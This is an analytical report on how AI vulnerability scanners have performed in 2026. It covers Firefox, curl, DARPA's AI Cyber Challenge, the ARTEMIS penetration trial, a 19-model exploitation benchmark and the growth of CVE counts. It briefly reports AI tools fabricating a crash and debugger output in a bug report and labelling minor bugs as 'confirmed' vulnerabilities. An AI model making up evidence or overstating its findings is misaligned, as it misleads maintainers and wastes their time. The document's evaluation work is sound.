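Firefox shows that a count of credited CVEs can be misleading. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 that Anthropic had found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VulnCheck's April list contains 22 Firefox CVEs from 24 February, all naming Anthropic's researchers, and six more followed in March.

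Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview, and in April it announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with the model (post quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Only three CVEs for that release credited Anthropic or Claude. The newer model therefore had far fewer credited CVEs than the older one, 3 compared with 22, even though Mozilla fixed 12 times as many flaws found with it.

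The difference probably comes from who filed the reports. Anthropic's researchers reported the first 22 flaws as outsiders, so each flaw got its own CVE and a credit. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview on its own code, and Mozilla has long grouped many of the memory errors its staff find under a single CVE for each release. Whether a flaw added to Anthropic's count could therefore depend on who found it.

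Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that only months earlier, the company had regarded most AI-written bug reports to open-source projects as "unwanted slop" that was easy to produce but slow to answer. Its engineers then built a harness on top of their existing fuzzing system. The harness writes and runs test cases to filter out suspected bugs it can't reproduce. A summary by daily.dev reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and that April's releases fixed 423 security bugs in total.

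This is better confirmation than a verdict from a firm that Anthropic engaged, because Mozilla is responsible for Firefox and had to change the code. Mozilla was working with Anthropic and both benefited from the publicity, but a browser maker has little reason to invent 180 serious flaws in its own product. The 12-fold increase is less reliable as a comparison of the two models, because Mozilla started building its harness with Opus 4.6 and then developed it further, running many searches in parallel on separate parts of the code. Measuring what the model alone contributed would require running both models through the same harness on the same version of Firefox.

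The Firefox fixes also undermine the claim that Glasswing led to only 217 fixes in seven months. These 271 fixes are probably missing from both the 217 and the 629, because Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws that Anthropic reported, and its published list of CVEs includes none for the browser itself.

But Mozilla's success is weak evidence of how quickly other projects will fix their flaws, because Mozilla was repairing its own product with its own engineers. In its May update, Anthropic similarly reported that companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The open-source projects on the ledger had patched 97 by then, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to their reliance on volunteers.

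## curl: one program, several AI scanners and a maintainer who publishes the verdicts

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data over networks. Its team is much smaller than Mozilla's, which had its own engineers and a partnership with Anthropic, and the scanning companies have no say in curl's verdicts on their findings. curl has more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a May 2026 post by Stenberg, its founder and lead developer.

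The curl code is a hard test for a scanner. It is about 176,000 lines of C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make, and its developers have run fuzzers and conventional code analysers on it for years. Tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath have all searched it, so their results are easier to compare than results from different programs.

Outsiders can also check most of the verdicts. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled suspected flaws of low or medium severity in public, on GitHub. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), each report starts with the label "vuln:ASSESS". After discussion, the maintainers replace that label with a severity level or with "vuln:NONE", which means they consider the problem an ordinary bug at most. Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reconsider a verdict if someone argues convincingly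 against it.

curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, so the people who wrote a flaw also decide whether it gets a CVE. They might be too lenient with their own code, or too quick to dismiss a report when they are tired, but the evidence is now public, so others can read it and object.

### From invented crashes to accurate reports

curl began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. For several years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 that share had fallen to about 5%, and about 20% of the reports were what Stenberg called AI slop in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives an example in which the faulty function didn't exist and the reporter's AI had made up the crash and the debugger output.

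LWN reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People could get around a ban by opening a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, having paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved them back in March, partly because GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports. The rewards did not come back with HackerOne, and curl's current disclosure policy rules them out.

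The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused new submissions in March too. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was helping people find flaws faster and in more places. The 80/20 split no longer suited projects that already had more reports than they could handle.

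By then the reports to curl were improving. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, and more of the rest described real bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent in rubbish for money, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of reports went up after the rewards ended. Better models are the likelier cause, since maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

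### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, one accepted

Stenberg was due to get access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but weeks passed and he never got it. Instead, someone who already had the model scanned curl and sent a report on 6 May 2026. Stenberg hasn't named this person. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

curl's security team spent several hours on the five. It accepted one as a vulnerability of low severity and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

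"Confirmed" meant only that the AI had checked its own reading. According to the report's note on method, several agents read files in parallel, and the main session then compared each candidate finding with the source code before recording it. Rereading can catch a misunderstood line, but it is less useful for deciding what curl guarantees its users, which was the problem with all three false alarms.

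One accepted finding out of five gives a precision of 20%, but with so few findings the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 72%. The report also described bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all, praised the explanations and found barely any false alarms among them.

Earlier scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had produced far more, leading to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. That is roughly one vulnerability for every 20 fixes, similar to the ratio in the Mythos report. The totals don't reliably show which tool is best, because the other three had already found the easier bugs over many months before Mythos started. A fair comparison would run all four on the same older version of curl with the same budget.

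Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since it seemed no better than earlier AI tools, or not by enough to matter. In the same post, Stenberg called AI analysers significantly better than any traditional tool at finding security flaws.

The post also describes what the AI tools do better. They can detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes. They can check code written for systems on which curl's developers can't run their usual analysers, and they can draw on information about network protocols and other libraries to find where curl misuses them. Stenberg had seen them find more flaws of familiar kinds, but no new kind of flaw.

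### What the scan missed

Mythos may have found little in curl because the program was already well audited. The scan report described curl as one of the most thoroughly tested C programs in existence and considered new flaws unlikely in its most heavily used parts. Stenberg partly agrees. He has pointed out that bugs get harder to find as developers fix the easy ones, and that Mythos might do much better on other programs.

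But curl still had many flaws. On 11 May, Stenberg counted 188 published CVEs in the project's history. By the 2 September release, security fixes totaled 215, and Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for the 14 October release. That makes 49 in about five months, of which the May scan had found one. If all 49 were already in the code in May, the scan's recall was at most about 2%. Developers may have introduced some later, so the true figure could be higher, but the scan almost certainly missed most of the existing flaws.

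By 17 November, Stenberg had counted 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed during 2026. In April, he had expected curl to publish closer to 50 in the whole year. The 81 are roughly a third of all the vulnerabilities on record for the 30-year-old program. Many people found them using many tools, so no single vendor can take credit for them.

The low recall may reflect how someone used Mythos as much as the model itself. Stenberg couldn't adjust the instructions or ask for a second attempt, and he doesn't know what the scan cost. An agent that starts by assuming the main code is clean may also search it less thoroughly.

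Later scans also missed flaws. curl had three CVEs pending on 24 August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos and Codex Security were reporting nothing more. By 28 August it had ten, and six of the seven additions came from AISLE's batch, according to Fort.

By early October, according to Stenberg, curl's maintainers had also received a report of a flaw they rated high in severity, CVE-2026-92392. They had published only two others at that level since 2021, the latest in 2023. They brought the next release forward by a few weeks to get the fix out. If the flaw was already in the code in August, Mythos and Codex Security both missed it.

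### OSS Scanner's 45 claims

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Because nobody reviews its reports first, the results show what the agents produce before an outside firm filters anything.

On 5 November an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. Anthropic's system rated one medium severity and 44 low. Each came with a written report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. The package also contained 23 findings that the system had classed as ordinary bugs.

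*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all low in severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. For the last one, the scanner identified correct code as the flaw and proposed a patch that, if applied automatically, would have introduced the vulnerability described in the finding.

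Precision is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if all real defects count. Both figures are correct, and a vendor or a critic could quote either one. The table compares this batch with two earlier ones.

| Batch sent to curl in 2026 | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Real defects of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| AISLE, August | 29 | At least 6 (21%) | Up to 28 (97%), according to AISLE |
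| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |

The batches are too small to rank the tools by the share accepted as vulnerabilities, and curl's standards changed between August and November.

Stenberg notes that 11% is below the 2026 average for reports to curl. If that average was still near April's 15–16%, OSS Scanner fell short by only about two findings in 45, which could easily be chance. Its share of ordinary bugs was much more unusual, at 80% compared with an average of about 43% earlier in the year. Counting both vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs, 91% of OSS Scanner's reports described a real defect, compared with somewhat under 60% of typical reports. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

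The score is low partly because curl's maintainers decided to gradually raise the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now reject more far-fetched cases. Nobody has rated the 45 findings by the old standard, but if a quarter of the 36 ordinary bugs had counted as vulnerabilities under it, precision would have been 31%. The 91% figure doesn't depend on the threshold.

On Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. The curl results show how such a high rate and a maintainer's scepticism can both be justified. If the firms count a minor bug with some conceivable security angle as real, they might have approved about 91% of the curl batch, whereas the maintainers accepted 11%. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic mostly sends the firms findings that look serious, and nearly everything in the curl batch was low severity.

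As of 18 November, the maintainers had not examined the 23 findings that the scanner labelled ordinary bugs. If the maintainers find a vulnerability among them, the scanner will also have made the opposite mistake.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

Anthropic's system rated 44 of its 45 findings at the lowest severity level, so it didn't exaggerate the danger much. The disagreement was about what qualifies for that level. In an October talk, Stenberg said AI was great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

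People also disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In 2022 somebody reported that a malicious server could send curl into a loop, using up processor time until the transfer reached its time limit, if it had one. The reporter called this a vulnerability, but Stenberg decided it was only a bad bug, because a server can always stall a transfer and the programs most affected were those that already allowed transfers to run forever. The reporter didn't accept that. Both agreed on what the code did, so running the attack again would not have settled the argument.

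A proof of concept doesn't necessarily show that a finding is a vulnerability either. OSS Scanner supplied a way to reproduce each finding, which probably helps explain why so few were imaginary, but the maintainers still didn't consider most of them vulnerabilities.

Maintainers have good reasons to be strict, because every CVE creates work for other people. Stenberg describes a call with a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. Another application had installed the copy, so curl's developers couldn't safely replace it, and the company had to find out which one. That effort is worthwhile for a dangerous flaw but hard to justify for one that nobody could plausibly exploit.

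There is also a case for being less strict, because attackers can combine minor flaws, as XBOW's agents did with three flaws in Chrome, and curl's maintainers can't know how every program uses their library. A problem that looks harmless in curl alone may be more serious in a product they have never seen.

A scanner could avoid some of the disagreement by applying each project's own rules. curl's disclosure policy gives examples of problems the project doesn't consider vulnerabilities, and an agent could check its findings against these examples before choosing a label. The three false alarms in May, which concerned documented limitations, look like the easiest kind to catch this way. Better labels would also make vendors' totals more meaningful. If Anthropic adds this batch to its count of disclosed vulnerabilities, the count will rise by 45, although curl recognises five of them as vulnerabilities.

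### What the reports cost the maintainers

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven that usually sent a first reply within an hour. Assessing a report took a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. During one stretch in October 2026, about ten reports arrived every day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly note of 24 October that he had spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

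Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A maintainer can often dismiss an invented crash quickly, but has to understand an accurate report before deciding whether the bug affects security. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw.

The time spent on each accepted vulnerability is the time per report divided by the precision. Suppose each of OSS Scanner's 45 reports took four hours of the maintainers' time, which is at the low end of Stenberg's range. The batch would then have taken 180 hours, or 36 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities. Counting the other 36 bugs as well, it would have taken 4.4 hours per real defect, so whether the service is worth joining depends on how much the project values fixing those bugs.

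Stenberg values the bugs the scanner found, but less than the ones users report. Users usually complain because curl failed at something they were trying to do, while the scanner mostly found theoretical problems that no user had run into. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still outstanding on 18 November.

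The curl team can't simply ignore AI-written reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that the reports are typically accurate, and that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because an AI found it would only hurt curl's users. Some of the developers also sell support for curl, so their contracts require them to keep it secure.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work the reports had been displacing, such as reviewing new features and improving neglected code. No emergency came up, and paying customers still received support. Stenberg considers the pause a success and would probably repeat it. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether attackers found something in the meantime, so the pause doesn't show that waiting a month is safe.

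To cope with the load, the curl team also decided to handle minor flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes maintainers who are close to their limit and expect the flood of reports to last for months. Working in the open lets volunteers help assess reports and write fixes. Over the past few years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity, so the change moves most of the work out of the private channel. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, recommends that other overloaded projects do something similar.

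Somebody may underrate a flaw, as Agarwal's reviewers did with lcms2, and publish it before a fix exists. curl limits this risk by keeping suspected high and critical flaws private and by letting reporters who are unsure of the severity ask privately first. The policy is only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet on how often a publicly reported flaw turns out to be serious.

Stenberg may reconsider whether curl should stay in OSS Scanner if the scanner's findings remain this trivial. Leaving might not save much work, since he expects that other people with capable tools would have found many of the same problems and reported them one at a time.

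## Tests run by outsiders: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and a trial on a university network

curl's maintainers can judge the reports they receive, but they can't know how many flaws the scanners missed. An outside organiser can find out by planting flaws in a program and counting how many an agent finds. The organiser can also fix the rules before anyone starts, take away points for wrong answers and record what each entrant spends. Vendors rarely publish all of this about their own tests.

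The largest test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Taesoo Kim and other designers of MDASH won it before joining Microsoft. The final took place in August 2025, so its scores are now dated. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, lists OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 as the models the winning system used most, and all three are several generations old.

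### Seven systems without human help

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Each finalist's system had to find and repair flaws, and combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. The rules AIxCC (2025) published two months earlier also banned systems from "phoning home".

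For about 143 hours, the organisers sent out tasks based on real open-source programs in C and Java, including curl. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the program, while in others it was in a recent change, which narrowed the search. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The fullest account of the final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by organisers and finalists. Kim directed the analysis and a gift from the winning team helped pay for it, but the scores come from the organisers' database. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that no language model could have seen them in training. A few were real flaws discovered while the organisers were preparing the tasks. Eight tasks had no planted flaw.

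| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | Make the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Remove the flaw and keep the program working |
| Verdict on a code scanner's warning | 0.5 to 1 | Say correctly whether the warning was valid |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Link the submissions that concern the same flaw |

Points for the first three kinds of submission fell by up to half as the deadline approached. The organisers tested each patch against every team's attacks and then reviewed the patches by hand.

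They also reduced a system's score on each task according to its share of wrong submissions. A system that was wrong half the time lost 6%, and one wrong 60% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit a rule in which the loss is the fourth power of the share of wrong submissions (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The penalty was therefore tiny when only a small share was wrong, but it rose steeply as that share grew. The security company Theori would have come second without this penalty, but it came third and won $1.5 million less.

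### What 54 out of 63 means

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some older accounts report 77% and 61% for the final.

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, whereas a customer would normally use one. Team Atlanta, the winner, submitted correct proofs of 43 different flaws. Its recall was at most 68%, which assumes that all 43 were planted flaws. The last-placed team, Lacrosse, proved one flaw.

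These numbers measure reliability as well as skill. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory early on, and the system never recovered. Two other systems performed worse after a task on the network analyser Wireshark that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only ran standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

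They also measured how much of the work needed AI. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. The finalists' systems together found 22 of the other 29, or 76%. This figure is probably a better guide to what AI adds than 86%, because most of the programs already undergo regular fuzzing, and the flaws left in old code tend to be ones that fuzzing has missed. It may still overstate what AI would add in an open search, since 15 of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change.

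Patches were harder to check than proofs, because a validator can show that an attack no longer works but may not detect that the repair has broken something else. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents a working attack for each flaw and asked for a repair. Two experts then read the patches that had passed automatic checks, which confirmed that each patch compiled, stopped the attack and passed the project's own tests. The experts rejected 38% of those from Claude Code and 46% of those from the other agent. One rejected patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave some pixels the wrong colour. Among the finalists, the share of correct patches was 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for second-placed Trail of Bits, but only 32% for Theori and 23% for the fourth-placed team, mostly because those two submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks.

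### How realistic the planted flaws were

As with Microsoft's test driver for MDASH, the recall applies only to flaws like the planted ones. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer says the flaws were planted to give teams "actual and perhaps even realistic flaws to find". The doubt about whether they were realistic seems fair.

Some of the flaws were artificially easy to repair. At least three, including one in curl, were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking game, and a system only had to delete them. Others were artificially hard to reach. Two of the curl flaws could be triggered only by an input that passed through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and no system triggered either. Five of the 63 flaws were the same mistake repeated within one function of a networking program, so a system that understood the mistake once could earn credit for all five.

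The systems also found real flaws, which don't have this problem. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, 12 of them in Java programs, and the teams supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that the firm handling disclosure reproduced and confirmed 27 issues. The total probably grew as people worked through the submissions, though the sources don't reconcile their counts. As in any search of real code, these finds don't give a recall figure.

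### The $152 task

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and contrasted it with bug bounties, which can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure more narrowly, as the cost of one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which would mean about 2,400 successes at $152 each. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' analysis imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. The 2,400 may include repeats, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

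A bounty usually pays once for each new flaw, so it is fairer to divide the $359,000 by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, which gives about $5,000 per flaw, patches included. Even this overstates what one system would cost, because several teams paid to find the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or $2,400 for each flaw it proved. These figures exclude the two years of engineering beforehand.

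### What the released systems have done since

All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months later the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, because they depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build it, adapted it to run on an ordinary local machine. It then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

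DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of that money. Theori now sells its system as Xint, and Trail of Bits has concentrated on open-source software and medical devices.

The teams first had to change their systems to produce reports that maintainers can read, because in the contest a system could send its evidence straight to a scoring program. The systems also had to handle a wider range of inputs and look for natural flaws instead of planted ones. The later finds are good evidence that the underlying methods work outside the contest, but they don't show that the 86% would hold there.

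### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a live network

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had access to the source code. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, instead tested ten professionals, six existing agent set-ups and their own system, ARTEMIS, on a live university computer science network with about 8,000 machines.

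ARTEMIS has a supervisor that hands out tasks to sub-agents and a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers tried two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, with about ten hours of active work. The researchers counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours. Somebody watched every agent and could stop it at any time.

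Each valid finding earned points for its severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for technical complexity:

complexity = difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation

If a participant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers instead subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points. The table shows some of the 15 participants that made submissions.

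| Rank | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, and that result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. Its precision is less certain, since 9 of its 11 submissions were valid, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 98%. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid.

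The version of the agent that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18-an-hour version came seventh, which is easy to miss because the study's summary mentions the $18 rate close to the second-place result. Model prices may have changed since the trial.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a remote-access tool. ARTEMIS missed it because the attack required clicking through a graphical interface, and instead reported some minor faults in the same tool. It also reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional managed to breach. The professionals' browsers would not open the server's outdated web page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line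 tool that could ignore the browser warning.

The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, including the one in TinyPilot, and it then found each at least once. Its main weakness was therefore in identifying where to look, since it could usually carry out the attack once it had a hint.

The trial covered one network, and each version of ARTEMIS ran on it once. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, which might favour people who build on earlier findings. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so it was a poor test of whether an agent could avoid detection. The researchers built ARTEMIS themselves, although the university's staff helped to triage the findings. It seems safe to conclude that by late 2025 a well-designed agent could compete with good professionals on a short test, and that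 the harness mattered a great deal, since GPT-5 came seventh in one harness and last in another.

### Nineteen models against 300 servers

The strongest independent test of 2026 is probably the one in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It gave 19 models the same harness and targets, and the researchers released both. They chose 30 known vulnerabilities with CVEs, all of which let an attacker run commands on a server. They built ten servers around each vulnerability, adding one or three services with no known flaw as distractions.

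The agent received only the server's address and had 40 minutes or 40 steps to take control. An attempt succeeded only if the agent got a working command line on the server, so a false alarm could not count as a success. Success rates on servers with one distraction ranged from 12% to 69.3%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scoring highest. Adding two more distractions made little difference, and Gemini still succeeded on 68.7% of those servers.

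A server counted as a success if any of three attempts worked. Gemini's success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 23%, if only one of the three attempts worked on each server it beat, to 69%, if all three did. The 300 servers also contain only 30 different flaws. For the 150 servers with one distraction, the 95% interval would be about 61% to 77% if Gemini's results were independent, but about 51% to 85% if servers with the same flaw always gave the same result.

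The task was also narrower than the title suggests. The agents had Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, so they mostly had to identify the vulnerable service, pick the right attack and set it up. Gemini exploited one flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit contained an attack for it. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools, such as Metasploit lacking a suitable attack, and 42% to agents using the tools badly. Some agents scanned only the low-numbered ports and missed the vulnerable service. The results are therefore good evidence of how well agents attack servers missing old patches, but weak evidence of how well they find new flaws.

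Tests built on public material also risk leakage. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents on three well-known practice machines, warns that the models may have seen published solutions. An organiser can check for this by keeping some tasks secret and comparing scores. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this with eleven models and found that average scores on public and secret tasks differed by only 2.7 percentage points, so leakage was apparently a small problem there. Luo and colleagues had no secret set, so nobody can make the same check on the 300 servers.

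### How quickly the scores go out of date

The newest models in Luo and colleagues' test came out in December 2025. Models that did better on a general benchmark also broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on servers with one distraction, so current models would probably exceed 69.3%, though it is hard to say by how much. A model that can write its own attacks would no longer depend on those in Metasploit.

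Scores on CyberGym-E2E, where Microsoft reported 92.3% in November, give some idea of how fast agents are improving. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tested models from late 2025 on 615 of the benchmark's tasks, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per run. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82% of the flaws when it was given an input that triggered them. When it had to find a flaw itself, it produced a crash in 25% of the tasks and completed a patch that passed the project's tests in 19%. Gemini 3 Pro did best on that last measure, at 23%. Microsoft may have used a different measure or a larger budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the rise from 23% to 92% is too large to attribute to a change in method without evidence, so an independent score from 2025 is a poor guide to the limits of current agents.

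## What the public vulnerability record shows in total

The public catalogue of CVEs is growing much faster than usual, as we would expect if agents are finding real flaws as quickly as their vendors report. No single vendor controls the total, although large companies such as Microsoft and Oracle assign the CVEs for their own products.

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July, nearly as many as in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its 2025 total of 48,150.

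The rise has been steepest since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) shows 4,305 CVEs in January, 5,814 in April, 7,952 in June and 10,536 in August. Another tracker, Zero Day Clock, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months. If its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, organisations published about 530 CVEs a day between the end of August and mid-November, and at that pace the year's total will be roughly 120,000. According to Computer Weekly, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, estimated in February that the total had a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000.

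### Serious flaws and record releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, excluded less reliable submissions by counting only CVEs reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. In June these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before the Mythos announcement. The rise is therefore not limited to trivial reports about obscure software. Epoch AI cautions that some of the rise may come from greater interest in finding bugs, and that whoever submits a flaw often assigns its severity score.

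Most of the flaws added across the whole catalogue are less serious ones. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share rated critical roughly halved as the total grew.

Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time, and more than 1,400 in October. November's release fixed 1,093 and brought the year's total above 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase.

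Oracle's July release contained 1,449 patches, up from 309 a year earlier. Its next quarterly release, in October, had 1,295 patches for 1,209 CVEs, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*. In November, Oracle (2026) announced another 652 in one of the smaller updates it issues between quarterly releases.

These totals depend on what each source counts. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) lists 200 Microsoft flaws for June but leaves out 360 browser flaws that Microsoft also patched that month. Oracle's 1,449 patches in July fixed 1,235 separate CVEs, because one flaw can affect several products.

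The rise is also uneven across vendors. After Oracle's July release, UpGuard found that SAP, Cisco, IBM and Apple were still near their usual levels. IBM's count has since nearly tripled from one quarter to the next, according to SOCRadar.

### Why more CVEs don't have to mean worse software

Better searching is probably the main cause of the rise. Bressers, who works at VulnCheck, attributes most of the current volume to AI-assisted discovery. The 442 CVEs that VulnCheck links to Anthropic are less than 0.5% of the total, so nearly all of the rise comes from other people and companies. Microsoft's figures are also consistent with better searching, since Windows can't have acquired ten times as many flaws in one year. In May Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI was finding problems in code its engineers had already studied closely. A new CVE for an old flaw doesn't mean that the software got worse.

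More code also means more flaws. SOCRadar lists 581 CVEs for OpenClaw, a recent AI agent, more than it lists for Mozilla or Cisco. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports FIRST's advice that companies plan around the growing number of products they run, because that number affects their workload more than the number of bugs does.

Looser counting also explains some of the rise. The CVE Program has allowed more organisations to assign CVEs. Between January and April, organisations published 6,420 more CVEs than FIRST had forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that greatly increased their output. The Linux kernel team assigns CVEs to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the grounds that any bug could turn out to affect security (Jericho, 2026, *What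 Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*).

Convincing reports of flaws that don't exist could also add to the count. A speaker at the DEF CON security conference, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said some AI-written reports take so long to check that it may be easier to accept them and make the fix.

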